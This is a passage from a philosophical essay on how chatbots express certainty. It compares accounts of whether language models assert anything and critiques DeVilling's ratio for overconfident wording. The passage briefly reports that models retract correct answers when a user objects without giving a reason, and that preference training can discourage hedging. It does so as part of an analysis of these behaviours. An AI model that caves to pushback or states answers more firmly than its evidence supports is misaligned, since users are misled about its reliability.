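The change is zero if the two directions are at right angles. Later layers could still mix them, so a researcher would also have to check the answers. After steering, the coded value should fall while the claim stays the same, and the model should repeat that claim as often as before. Ji and colleagues' intervention doesn't meet this standard, because it turned many claims into refusals.

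### Whose commitment is it?

Finding the mechanism behind "probably" wouldn't settle who, if anyone, is committed to the claim. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* describes an influential view on which asserting something means committing oneself to its truth. A person who says "it's probably Canberra" makes a qualified commitment. It is less clear who makes that commitment when a chatbot produces the same words.

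On Halliday's functional account, the speaker is a role in an exchange, filled by whoever gives information, and "probably" has its meaning because the speaker could have chosen "certainly", "possibly" or no modal at all. This account has a clear advantage for chatbots, because a user who asks for the capital of Australia can understand and act on "it's probably Canberra" without a theory of how the program works inside. Its weakness is that it requires very little of a speaker. Williams and Bayne imagine ants that happen to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The ants assert nothing, but if they had spelled out "Canberra is probably the capital", a coder could still give the sentence median value.

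Williams and Bayne take seriously several differences between chatbots and the ants. Developers train chatbots to be informative, and people go on using them because they often are. People count a false sentence as a mistake in a factual answer but not in a story they requested, so they already distinguish a chatbot's assertions from its fiction. Chatbots also defend and explain their statements, mostly avoid contradicting themselves, and retract errors. Retraction is the least convincing of these, since models also retract correct answers when a user objects without giving a reason.

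Other philosophers think models lack something essential. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have these intentions. Belief is another common requirement. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that the concept of assertion depends on the speaker being able to choose whether to say what he believes, as a liar can. Grice's more demanding account of 1957 requires the speaker to intend to produce a belief in the hearer, to intend the hearer to recognise that intention, and to intend the belief to arise partly because of that recognition.

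In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) rely less on what goes on inside the speaker. They hold that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and must be open to sanction by others. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, while one that developers have fine-tuned for correctness may meet it but still fails the second. According to Williams and Bayne's summary, an asserter is open to sanction when others keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it.

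Butlin and Viebahn defend the last condition with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its reliability and it responds to their complaints, but nobody would say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it. They think current chatbots are in the same position, because there is little reason to believe that chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

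Williams and Bayne accept much of this but deny that assertion is all or nothing. When a toddler who is asked about their day answers "zoo!", it is unclear whether the child has asserted anything. Toddlers only partly understand their words, and losing credibility isn't really bad for them either. Williams and Bayne call toddlers and chatbots "proto-asserters", meaning that they have some features of asserters or have them to a limited degree. The thermometer doesn't qualify, because it can't explain its readings or switch to telling a story.

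This is a good reply to the claim that chatbots understand nothing, because understanding comes in degrees. It is less satisfying on accountability, because people can treat a toddler's words leniently partly on the grounds that the child will grow into someone who has to answer for what they say, and a chatbot need not.

Perhaps a person or company makes the assertion through the chatbot. The philosopher Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to the request a child makes when her father sends her to buy flour, which is really the father's request. This account fits a police department that uses a program to issue fines and stands behind all of them. It fits an ordinary chatbot less well, because the developers haven't seen the answer and may not endorse it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that users can't make sense of a conversation with a chatbot unless they hold the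 chatbot itself responsible for its words. Alternatively, users may be playing along with a fiction. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that the outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within a game of make-believe.

| Account | Who is committed by "it's probably Canberra" |
|---|---|
| Halliday's functional view, applied to chatbots | Whatever fills the role of speaker |
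| Butlin and Viebahn | Not the chatbot |
| Williams and Bayne | The chatbot, in a partial sense |
| Nickel's proxy view | The person or company behind the chatbot, if there is one |
| Mallory | A fictional speaker |

A coder would give "I think it's Canberra" median value under every account. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the code still records what the words would convey if a person had written them. The accounts matter more for orientation, because the sentence presents the judgement as the speaker's own. If there is no speaker, the judgement belongs to nobody, although the words still convey moderate certainty. This is a further reason to treat commitment as a property of the wording.

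### Is confident wording a fault in itself?

*The Polite Liar* treats overconfident wording as a fault whether or not the model has beliefs. DeVilling doesn't attribute mental states to models and asks only whether an answer is worded more firmly than its support allows. In one example, a doctor who is 60 per cent sure of a diagnosis tells the patient "You definitely have X", which misleads the patient even if 60 per cent of such diagnoses are right.

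However, DeVilling's examples use two kinds of support. The doctor's support is a degree of confidence. In another example, a model tells a customer that a package should arrive in three to five days, although it has no access to the shipping records. That answer lacks evidence, however confident the model may be internally. When a model answers "Sydney" every time, its wording matches its internal confidence but goes beyond the evidence.

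DeVilling proposes to measure the problem with a ratio,

Φ = E[confidence] / E[evidence support],

where confidence means the firmness of the wording and E is an expected value. A result near 1 is supposed to show that wording and evidence match. But averages can hide errors in opposite directions. If one answer scores 0.9 for firmness and 0.5 for evidence, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9, both averages are 0.7 and Φ is exactly 1, though neither answer is worded appropriately. It would be better to compare the two quantities for each answer. DeVilling presents the ratio as a guiding principle and admits that nobody yet has a good way to measure evidence support.

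The essay's explanation of the fault goes further than its evidence. DeVilling borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who pays attention to the truth to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care what is true. He argues that training on human preferences puts models in the second group because it rewards satisfying answers and gives truth no weight. Experiments on reward models do show that this training can discourage hedges. But Butlin and Viebahn point out that developers also fine-tune some models for correctness, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth. Mazzaccara and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-4B asserts by default fits DeVilling's account, but they didn't compare the model before and after preference training, so the default could have come from ordinary text, where most statements are unhedged.

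DeVilling also assumes that a model makes an assertion when it produces a declarative answer, which Butlin and Viebahn deny. The complaint about wording does not depend on that assumption. If a machine puts a "contains no nuts" label on the wrong jar, the label encourages people to trust it more than they should, although the machine has asserted nothing. The people who built and used the machine are responsible for the label, and those who build and use a chatbot would likewise be responsible for its unwarranted "certainly".
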